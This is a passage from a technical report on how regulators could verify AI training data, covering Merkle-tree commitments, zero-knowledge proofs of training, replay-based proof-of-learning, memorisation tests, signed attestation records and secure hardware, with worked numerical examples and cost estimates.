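| B | 45 | 2,025 | 85 |
| C | 7 | 49 | 49 |
| D | 30 | 900 | 27 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 7, add the right one, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

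- **A and B:** 7 × 47 + 85 = 414, which leaves 26.
- **C and D:** 7 × 49 + 27 = 370, which leaves 79.
- **Root:** 7 × 26 + 79 = 261, which leaves 67.

The developer publishes 67. If it later changes document C from 7 to 8, the root becomes 75 and no longer matches.

To prove that C was in the dataset, the developer reveals C and two hashes: 27, for document D, and 26, for A and B together. The checker hashes C to get 49, hashes 49 with 27 to get 79, and hashes 26 with 79 to get 67, then compares 67 with the published root. The checker never sees the other three documents.

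The toy function is easy to cheat because a document with the number 90 also has the hash 49. The developer could substitute it for C unnoticed. Finding such a substitute is infeasible with SHA-256.

Each extra level doubles the number of documents a tree can hold, so 30 levels are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. An inclusion proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 960 bytes for 30 levels. A developer with ten trillion tokens of text, roughly 40 terabytes, can hash it all on a single server in hours.

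A regulator could use such a tree to fix China's sampling test, which lets a provider discard a failed sample and draw another. The provider would first deposit the tree's root and the number of documents. The authority would then pick 4,000 positions at random, and the provider would have to reveal the documents at exactly those positions, with inclusion proofs that total less than 4 megabytes.

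### Proving that a document is absent

A developer that sorts the hashes before building the tree can also prove that a document is not in the dataset. In the example, the order would be 27, 47, 49, 85. A document with the number 9 has the hash 81, which would fall between 49 and 85. The developer proves that 49 is in the third position and 85 is in the fourth, which leaves no room for 81. For a billion documents, the two inclusion proofs total less than 2 kilobytes.

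The argument fails if the tree isn't sorted throughout. A developer could put 81 in the first position and still show 49 and 85 side by side. One solution is to let each document's hash determine its position in the tree, with each bit meaning a turn left or right, so that a checker has only one place to look. Micali, Rabin and Kilian's zero-knowledge sets, which Sharma uses, work this way and don't reveal the hashes of neighbouring documents.

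Exact matching is a more serious weakness. Changing one comma in a document changes its hash, so Anthropic could in theory prove that a draft by Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute, was absent from its data even if the data contained the same draft without one comma. Both sides could reduce this problem by removing punctuation and converting text to lowercase before hashing, and by hashing short overlapping passages as well as whole documents. That would catch copied paragraphs, but not a paraphrase or a translation, because similar texts don't have similar hashes.

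### What a published root establishes

If a regulator received a root on 1 March, any later change to the dataset would change the root. But the root doesn't show that the developer copied the documents lawfully or used them to train a model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which protects records from tampering but doesn't prove that the training was computed correctly.

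A dishonest developer could commit to two datasets, a clean one and the real one, and later reveal whichever suited it. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only one commitment per model, before training begins. But the developer could still submit the commitment to the clean dataset and train on the other.

### How a proof of training links data to weights

A zero-knowledge proof of training ties a model's finished weights to a declared dataset. The developer publishes one commitment to the dataset and another to the finished weights. It then proves that it knows a dataset and weights that match these commitments, and that running a stated training program on that dataset, from stated starting weights, produces the finished weights.

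The proof software first rewrites the training as a long list of equations between whole numbers. Checking every equation would mean repeating the training, so many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which verifies the sum of a very large table by examining a single point.

Suppose the developer has committed to a secret table and claims that its four entries add up to 14:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
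| X = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| X = 1 | 2 | 4 |

1. The developer sends the row totals, 8 and 6. The checker confirms that they add up to 14.
2. The checker picks a random value for X, say 5. A straight line that passes through 8 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1 reaches −2 at X = 5, so −2 is the new claim.
3. The developer extends each column along a line to X = 5, which gives −2 and 0. The checker confirms that these add up to −2.
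4. The checker picks a random value for Y, say 3. The line from −2 to 0 reaches 4 there. The developer now opens its commitment at this one point to prove that the extended table really has the value 4.

A developer who claimed a total of 15 would have to send a false line in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so an X chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁵ values, as in real systems, will almost certainly expose the difference. Each round halves the table, so a billion entries take 30 rounds. To keep the table secret, the developer also masks the numbers it sends.

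If such a proof covers every training step, it establishes exhaustiveness, because it accounts for every update to the weights and so rules out any influence from undeclared text. The developer could then add a proof of absence to support an exclusion claim, subject to the limits of exact matching.

A cryptographic proof can bind a developer to a declared dataset only under certain conditions. The starting weights must not come from earlier undeclared training, and the developer must not be able to pick them for its own purposes. Deriving the random starting values from the dataset's hash, which the next section explains, helps with this. The training code must not contain hidden data. The regulator must also confirm that the model the public uses has the committed weights. If another model wrote some of the training data, the proof does not cover what that model was trained on.

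### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Policharla, a member of that team, reports in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2024) that proving a training run on a 4-gigabyte dataset took about 4,000 times as much work as the training itself. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the data.

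In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving how a deep neural network was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), citing the original paper, reports that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. This is far slower than the speed Liu and Sharma cite for another system on a model of similar size, probably in part because Kaizen merges the proofs of successive steps into one short proof.

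The jump to language models came in 2025, with fine-tuning. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The table gives the times that Liang and colleagues list for the two earlier systems, alongside those for zkLoRA:

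| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time for commitments | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | About 1,000 | A whole training run | 3,690 seconds | 600 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10.1 million | One training step | 218 seconds | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | 3 to 13 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 156 to 554 seconds | 122 to 249 seconds | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |

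Progress has been smaller than the growth in model size suggests, because LoRA changes only a tiny share of the weights. But checking a proof is fast in all three systems, so the developer does nearly all the computation and a regulator could check proofs on ordinary computers.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report faster LoRA proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, at 17 to 31 seconds for a step with 2,048 tokens. Their design also commits to each item's source and licence, and to limits on how much of each source is used in training. A developer could therefore prove that it respected a licence's limit on use, but not that the licence was genuine. The design replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model's predictions slightly worse.

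Other proofs cover properties of the data or the model. Garg and colleagues' framework lets a developer prove statistics about its dataset, such as each group's share of the records, without revealing the records themselves. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system that proves in minutes that a decision tree satisfies demographic parity, meaning that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Such proofs suit a regulator that has already chosen how to measure bias.

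*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to datasets that an authority has signed, and saves time by not proving every training step. This could help show, for example, that a medical model was trained on an approved dataset. But a proof that skips steps is poorly suited to ruling out training on other data.

### Proving how a finished model behaves

The title of Liang and colleagues' October 2026 paper describes zkLLMPoT as a "proof of training for large language models," but the system doesn't prove how anyone trained a model. It proves how a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses:

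1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the model's loss.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the reported score.

The developer can't adjust the model to suit the texts because it commits before seeing them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover training.

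Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. They added up separate measurements of the main operations, some of them interpolated, rather than timing a complete proof at that size. The measurements used artificial numbers with the dimensions of a real model. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for this model, but the developer does this only once.

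The system would help with the tests on finished models because a provider could prove, without handing over its weights, that the token probabilities it gives a regulator come from the committed weights.

The results would still be only as informative as the test. Liang and colleagues suggest using a low loss on a text as a sign that the model memorised it, which is a simple form of membership inference. A cryptographic proof that the loss is 2.0 doesn't make that loss stronger evidence that the developer used the text. Liang and colleagues also warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

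### The distance to frontier training

The zkLoRA results allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to prove a large training run. In the slowest case, a model with 13 billion weights, the commitments and the proof for one example took 554 + 249 = 803 seconds. Suppose the example had 2,048 tokens. Training normally takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this step would need

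6 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations

An A100 in ordinary use performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would finish the training in 1.3 seconds. The proof therefore takes about 600 times as long as the training. If the example was shorter than assumed, the ratio is higher. Ordinary pretraining would also be harder to prove than LoRA, because it changes every weight.

At this rate, proving a run of 10 trillion tokens for a model of the same size would take one A100 about 124,000 years, or 100,000 of them about 15 months. For a model with a trillion weights, the same 100,000 chips would need almost a century if proving time rose in proportion to size. It may rise more slowly, as it did in these experiments, and newer chips are faster. But if the ratio of proving cost to training cost stayed near 600, a developer that spent $100 million on training would pay tens of billions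 of dollars for the proof.

Proving only some of the training steps would take less computation. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the developer commits to the intermediate results and later proves randomly chosen steps. Proving one step in a hundred would still take about six times as much computation as the training, and would almost always miss a dissertation used in a single step.

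Proving fine-tuning is feasible, however. Suppose a bank uses LoRA to adapt a 13-billion-weight model for scoring loan applicants, training on each of 10,000 examples once. At 803 seconds per example, the proofs, which would cover only the bank's own data, would take one A100 about 93 days. If the bank saved the intermediate weights and proved the steps in parallel, 100 chips could finish in less than a day.

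### Comparing a data owner's records with the trainer's

A developer that stole its training data can still produce a valid proof of training by committing to the stolen dataset and proving that it trained on it. Sharma addresses this problem with a protocol for three parties: a bank that suspects misuse of its customer records, a company that trained a model, and an auditor who must not see either side's data.

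1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, with a date.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data.
3. After the training, the company proves that it computed each step correctly from the committed data.
4. For each training record, the auditor checks a proof that the record is, or isn't, in the bank's set.

The auditor learns how many records overlap without seeing their contents. The bank can then compare that number with how many it licensed. In Sharma's tests on credit-card data, the protocol identified every record taken from the bank and never wrongly matched an independent one. For small regression models with at most 23 features per record, proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds and checking it about half a second. The membership check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record.

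The protocol uses two commitments to the training data, one organised by column for the training proof and one organised by row for the comparison with the bank, but it does not ensure that they contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records in the first and submit innocent ones in the second. Sharma considers closing this gap the most important task for future work.

The idea would suit Mestre's problem, since an auditor could compare his drafts with Anthropic's training data without either side handing over its text. But bank records have fixed fields, while a developer may cut, clean and rearrange a draft before training on it, and then the two versions wouldn't match. The membership checks for a billion documents would also total 20 terabytes and take 52 days if run one after another.

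### What the December 2026 findings mean for old records

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its notice mentions discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

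Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

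Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian criticises this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use for signatures and secure connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

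Proofs of training may be exposed to the same kind of weakness. Liao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues and Sharma all use an elliptic curve called BLS12-381. Valsorda doesn't list it among the affected curves, but its security depends on the same type of problem, the discrete logarithm. Given two public numbers g and h, where h = gˣ, nobody should be able to find x. A common commitment to a message m, with a random number r, is

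C = gᵐ × hʳ = g^(m + xr)

Anyone who found x could open the commitment to a different message. If x is 3, a commitment to the message 10 with r = 4 has the exponent 10 + 3 × 4 = 22, and a commitment to the message 7 with r = 5 has the same exponent, 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. A developer that could compute x could therefore swap the dataset behind an old commitment, or produce a valid proof of a training run that never took place. The original data would remain secret, because C is compatible with every possible message.

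This matters for long-term records, such as the documentation that Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep for ten years. If a regulator checked a proof in 2026 and kept a dated copy, a break discovered in 2030 would do it limited harm, but a proof first produced after that discovery would be worth little. Even an early date isn't a complete safeguard because, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, the weaknesses have always existed and someone else may have found them first.

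Merkle trees built with SHA-256 are probably safer, because they don't use elliptic curves. The NSA's remedy replaces methods for encryption keys and signatures, which suggests that hash functions aren't the problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises the possibility of "Minicrypt," a world in which public-key encryption fails but simpler tools survive. Hash commitments would still work there. Some proof systems also rely only on hash functions, and researchers have used one, Aurora, to prove the accuracy of decision trees.

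The receipt for a Merkle root may be weaker than the root. If a regulator signs and dates the receipt with an elliptic-curve signature, someone who broke the curve could forge a receipt with an earlier date. Signatures from secure hardware, which a later section covers, can have the same weakness. The regulator could protect old receipts by re-signing them with a post-quantum method before anyone can forge them, and by keeping its own copy of each root.

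Newer methods can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to replace an algorithm matters more than faith in any single one. The developer therefore has to keep the original training documents. If SHA-256 began to weaken, the developer would need them to build a new tree with another hash function, and the regulator would have to compare the two trees while it could still trust the old one.

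## Can a regulator check a training run by repeating parts of it?

A regulator can repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to catch a developer that used undeclared data in much of it. This might cost about 5 percent as much as the original training, far less than the zero-knowledge proofs in the previous section. But the regulator must see the data and the weights, and the developer must have saved a training transcript. The method usually misses a small amount of undeclared data used in only one part of the run.

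In a newer system called Training Witnesses, a program on the developer's own machines repeats the training steps, and the regulator checks a signed record. Repeating a run can't show what data produced the weights it started from, so a model built on another model needs a separate check of the earlier training.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. A thief has the finished weights but not the history that led to them. The owner therefore keeps a training transcript, including weights saved during training (checkpoints), and adds hashes of the data listed for each step.

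The checker picks a segment, which is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. It loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the later one. The owner can publish only the hashes at first and hand over the data for a segment when the checker asks for it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* applies the idea to regulation. A regulator that could reliably detect false transcripts could demand a transcript for every large training run, which would force developers to reveal their real data.

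A checkpoint must contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimizer state, the random number generator's state, and the run's position in the data, because changing any of these can change the next step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the optimizer state for Adam, a common optimizer, is twice the size of the weights. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take up about 12 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints about 12 petabytes.

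### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

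A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split it differently. The resulting errors are tiny, but they grow because each training step builds on the last.

Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a small image-recognition model. They repeated the training with the same data, order and starting weights, and compared the error with the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1 percent of that distance. Repeating the whole run gave about 96 percent, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings that make operations more predictable reduced this to 57 percent, but slowed training and made the model less accurate.

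A checker therefore has to repeat short segments and accept any result within a set distance of the saved weights. This tolerance must be larger than the error in an honest repeat, so a developer could cheat by adding a few undeclared documents, which may move the weights by less than the tolerance. Reuel and colleagues note that later researchers found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original scheme.

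### Making the repeat exact

Later work tried to remove the noise. In the method described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds after each operation, and logs which way it rounded the close cases. The checker uses the log to round those cases the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU, including when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and checking 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

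Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, instead fix the order in which the numbers in every sum are added. This added 67 percent to the training time of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on an A100 chip. At the time, their software worked on only one GPU at once.

In September 2026, Gensyn extended the method to a cluster of machines and released a model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. They also fixed the order of the data so that it doesn't depend on the number of machines. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so they invite many people to check individual steps. The method's core matrix operations run several times slower than the standard versions.

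Exact repeats make small changes detectable. If a developer slipped one undeclared document into a step and the checker happened to repeat that step, the weights would almost certainly differ, and the checker wouldn't have to decide whether the difference was large enough to matter. But if making training exactly repeatable slowed it by even 20 percent, a developer that spends $100 million on training would pay about $20 million more, so few developers are likely to do it unless a regulator requires it.

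Exact repeats also allow a regulator with little hardware to settle a dispute. Arun and colleagues propose a procedure in which two parties run the same training. If their final weights differ, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step. The regulator, acting as referee, repeats only that operation. This identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest, but somebody has to pay for the second training run.

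### What counts as a proof of training data

Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheats that cost less than the training, because someone who steals a model gains nothing if faking the proof costs as much as the owner spent on training. A developer trying to hide that it trained on a library of pirated books might be willing to spend more than that.

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for a proof of training data. The checker must accept a true report with probability at least 1 − δ₁. It must reject a report that names a different dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, no matter what feasible computation the developer used to produce the report. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be much smaller than one half.

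They don't claim to have met this standard. They offer tests that worked in their experiments and expect other researchers to look for ways around them.

### Three tests

**Retraining segments.** The checker starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, repeats the segment, and gets weights Ŵᵢ instead of the reported Wᵢ. The error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both versions of the segment moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5 percent. This is the most reliable of the tests but also the most expensive, so the checker can use it on only a few segments.

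**Memorisation.** Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly memorise the data they have just learned from. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

Suppose that before the model trains on a segment, its average loss is 3.00 on both the segment's texts and the held-out texts, so M is 0. After it trains on the segment, its average loss is 2.90 on the segment's texts and 2.98 on the held-out texts, so M rises to 0.08. M then falls slowly as the model trains on other data. If a developer claims to have trained on a segment but M doesn't jump at the expected checkpoint, the claim is suspect.

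This is a stronger version of the membership tests on finished models, because the checker has the weights from just before and just after the model supposedly saw each text, and can average over thousands of texts.

The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The checker finds the 10 percent of held-out texts with the smallest jumps, then calculates what share of the segment's texts have jumps that small. If the share is 2 percent, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent, of the segment. If the developer had skipped half, the expected share would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 percent, and the limit would rise to 60 percent.

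**A data order fixed by the dataset's hash.** A developer might train on one dataset and afterwards look for a cleaner one that appears to explain the same weights. To prevent this, the developer must calculate a seed from the dataset before training:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items, H is a hash function, and r is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one comma in one document would change both completely.

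The checker can recalculate the starting weights exactly and use memorisation to test the claimed order of the training data. It picks 100 texts that the model supposedly saw in a segment and counts how many show a larger increase in memorisation (M) than the median text in the training data. If the claimed order is false, the expected count is 50, and the probability of getting 65 or more by chance is below 0.2 percent.

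### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They then simulated several kinds of false report. The table also includes two kinds that the fixed seed is meant to prevent:

| Kind of false report | What detects it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments |
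| Checkpoints that no training produced | The missing jump in memorisation |
| Declared data that the developer skipped | The limit on skipped data, then retraining |
| Undeclared data that the developer added | Retraining, and sometimes an unusually large change in the weights |
| Specially chosen starting weights | A mismatch with the dataset's hash |
| Data made up or reordered to steer the weights | An order that doesn't match the dataset's hash |

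The new tests are cheap because the checker can use a 1 percent sample of the texts. It calculates four sets of losses: two for the segment's texts (before and after training on them), one for other training texts and one for held-out texts. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is

4 × 1 percent × 1/3 = 1.3 percent

of the original training. Retraining segments costs extra.

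Added data is the hardest to detect, because the checker can't measure how well the model memorised texts the checker doesn't know about. In the experiments, retraining revealed added GitHub data that made up 5 percent of a single segment. That is about 25 million tokens, or roughly the length of 190 dissertations.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss small additions and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. Memorisation also appears weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

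The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts. The model produces much of the data during the run, so the developer can't hash the full dataset beforehand. This is a serious gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in fine-tuning.

The checker also needs hardware that can repeat the segments, which may be difficult if the developer uses its own specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often until the pieces are small enough for the checker to repeat.

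### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a run has N segments, of which k are false, and the checker repeats s at random. If repeating a false segment always reveals it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 segments and 50 repeats, the results are:

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one |
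|---|---|
| 100 | About 99.5 percent |
| 50 | 93 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent |

The 50 repeats take about 5 percent of the original computation, or about $5 million for a run that cost $100 million. To raise the chance of catching at least one of 10 false segments to 95 percent, the checker would have to repeat 258 segments. If only one segment were false, the checker would have to repeat 950, almost the whole run.

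If Anthropic had trained on one of the drafts in the Claude transcript dispute and left it out of the transcript, an audit of 50 segments would miss it 95 percent of the time, even with exact repeats. Checking other segments wouldn't reveal the omission. Each repeat starts from the weights the developer saved, so the segments after the false one would all repeat correctly.

As with sampling from a committed dataset, the developer must hand over a fixed record before it learns which segments the checker will repeat. Xia and colleagues require this in their system for outsourced fine-tuning, where a client pays another company to adapt a model. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, they repeated 2,100 steps and got exactly the same results each time.

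The checker may improve the odds by focusing on suspicious steps. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the segments with the largest changes in the weights. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their changes in loss and weights are, then sample more of the unusual ones while still checking some of the rest. Their method cut the typical audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where a company had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. It increased the time by 38 percent when the company had skipped steps that didn't look unusual.

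Those savings are optimistic, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the false steps to decide how many samples to take. They also tested for changed settings and skipped steps, not undeclared data. A regulator would be safer choosing most segments at random. If a fine-tuning run is only a few hundred steps long, the regulator could repeat all of them.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma avoid both huge checkpoints and expensive repeats by the regulator. The developer runs a second program, the attestor, alongside the training. For each step:

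1. The attestor records a compact sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. The training code carries out the step, and the attestor records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The attestor draws a random number that depends on these records. With a probability of 1 percent, it repeats the step.
4. If it repeats the step, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
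5. It signs the records, links them to those of the previous step, and replaces the signing key.

The developer has to commit to the result of each step before it can know whether the attestor will repeat that step. It also can't keep restarting the run until no false step is selected for checking, because the regulator registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

A sketch works like a weighted total. Suppose three weights are 3, 6 and 3, and the sketch multiplies them by 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3:

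1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 7

Changing any one weight changes the total, but changing two can leave it at 7, as with 5, 5 and 3. In general, if the sketch contains l such totals for a row of weights, a change to the row must alter at least l + 1 weights to leave all the totals the same. A sketch is much smaller than a checkpoint, so the attestor can make one at every step.

### Searching the record for a text

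The records also allow searches for particular texts. The attestor hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in a batch. If L = 2 and a toy hash multiplies the first token by 10 and adds the second, a batch with the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 gives the hashes 31, 14 and 41. Someone looking for the tokens 1, 4 would calculate 14 and find it in the record.

If the record is complete and the search finds nothing in any step, the developer didn't train on that exact text during the run. This supports an exclusion claim, which tests on a finished model can't do. Like the hashes in the previous section, the search would miss a paraphrase or translation.

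Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute, could search such a record without giving Anthropic his drafts, if he knew how to convert them into tokens and hashes. Developers have a reason to refuse to publish their records, since authors could search them for evidence to use in lawsuits. A developer could instead give the record only to a regulator.

Because the attestor records each batch as the model uses it, the developer doesn't need to fix the dataset in advance. The system could therefore in principle cover reinforcement learning, though Liu and Sharma tested it on pretraining.

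### How far to trust the signed record

Liu and Sharma tested models of up to about 2 billion weights. At that size, training used at most 11 percent more memory than usual, in addition to the slowdown of up to 19 percent mentioned in the first section. The regulator can check the record as it arrives, without storing all of it.

With 1 percent of steps repeated, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But these changes were spread throughout the run. If k steps are false and repeating one always reveals it, the chance of detection is

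1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of catching at least one false step is 63 percent if there are 100 of them and 99 percent if there are 459. If there is only one, the chance is 1 percent, so the system is no better than retraining at finding a single hidden dissertation.

The case for the system rests largely on experiments, because the mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The guarantee has to allow for a false update that leaves the sketch and the optimizer state unchanged. If such an update altered 2,000 of 2 billion weights, comparing one random weight would reveal it only once in a million repeats. Ordinary training on undeclared data changes far more weights, and when Liu and Sharma tried to adjust a small model without changing its sketch, they found no way to alter its behaviour much without detection.

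It also depends on the disguise that protects the attestor on the developer's own machines. A developer that broke the disguise and extracted the signing keys could sign a false record. Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed after eight hours. They didn't commission a full professional security audit, and a large AI company could put far more effort into an attack than that.

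A zero-knowledge proof of the attestor's own work could replace the disguise, but it would take more computation. The next section covers chips that could protect such a program from the machine's owner.

The training code needs checking too, because a developer could store data inside the program instead of declaring it in a batch. The attestor therefore saves a fixed copy of the code for each step and measures its size. It also tries to prevent other software on the same machine from interfering, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

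### Starting weights of unknown origin

All of these checks begin with a set of starting weights, so they can miss earlier training. In the data trust example from the first section, a developer trains a model on a private scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. If the developer gives the regulator a transcript of only the second run, the regulator will be able to repeat every segment exactly, and every signed record will be valid. The list of data will be complete for that run, but it will omit the scraped dataset that the model was also trained on.

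A checker can test a developer's claim that training started from random weights. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test of whether the weights follow the declared random distribution. Their two image-recognition models failed it after an average of seven training steps and one training step respectively, when they were still barely better than guessing. The test would therefore expose most weights from earlier training, but Choi and colleagues warn that a determined developer could choose weights that look random and still suit its purpose. Calculating the starting weights from the dataset's hash is safer because the developer can't choose them freely.

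This doesn't work for fine-tuning, which has to start from an existing model. Liu and Sharma want their system to support fine-tuning, so they make no guarantee about the starting weights. They assume a regulator with a copy of those weights would notice if they contained a lot of undeclared information. This assumption looks weak, since nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights which ordinary documents the model was trained on. Xia and colleagues have the client and the company agree on a hash of the original model. The hash identifies that model but doesn't show what data it was trained on.

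As a remedy, Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust. Each model's transcript must refer to a verified transcript for the model it started from, all the way back to random weights. For Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from a Mistral model, the regulator would need transcripts from both its developer and Mistral. Each link also adds a chance of rejecting an honest developer. If a truthful transcript passes 99 percent of the time, a chain of four passes about 96 percent of the time.

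Many developers may not have saved a full transcript for existing models, and they can't reliably recreate one afterwards. A company that builds on such a model could prove only what data it added. The EU's public summary is already limited in a similar way, since a company that modifies another provider's model has to report only the data it used for the modification.

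## Can secure hardware vouch for what a model was trained on?

Some chips can sign a statement that a particular program, running on a particular dataset, produced a particular set of weights. On a single machine with eight current chips, the protection that makes this possible slows training by about 10 to 13 percent, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would take hundreds of times as much computation as the training itself. But the technology isn't ready for the large clusters that developers use to train frontier models. A signed statement also depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer, and it covers only the runs that a developer declares.

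### How a chip signs a statement about its software

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read, or alter without being detected. The chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that the main operating system never receives. On newer processors, the sealed area can hold a virtual machine with its own operating system, so a developer can run ordinary training software in it.

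Attestation tells an outsider what is running inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which has five steps:

1. When the sealed area starts, the processor hashes the code and settings loaded into it. The result is called a measurement.
2. The checker sends a random number, so that the owner can't pass off an old report as a new one.
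3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number, using a key held in the hardware.
4. The checker follows a chain of certificates from that key to the manufacturer, which confirms that the chip is genuine.
5. The checker compares the measurement with that of the program it expected.

The last step is useful only if somebody has read the program and checked that its code hides no data.

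CPUs alone are too slow to train large models, so recent NVIDIA GPUs also have a sealed mode. Each GPU signs a report about its software, then exchanges data with the CPU over an encrypted connection.

### From a dataset's hash to signed weights

A report signed at launch identifies the program but not the data it reads later. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, point out that such a report is hard to relate to any claim about the finished model. The program therefore has to hash the data as it trains, and the hardware has to sign those hashes too. An attested training run could work like this:

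1. The developer publishes a hash of its dataset.
2. The regulator reads the training program and notes its measurement.
3. The developer starts the program in the sealed area and sends it the regulator's random number.
4. The program generates random starting weights, then hashes each record as it trains on it.
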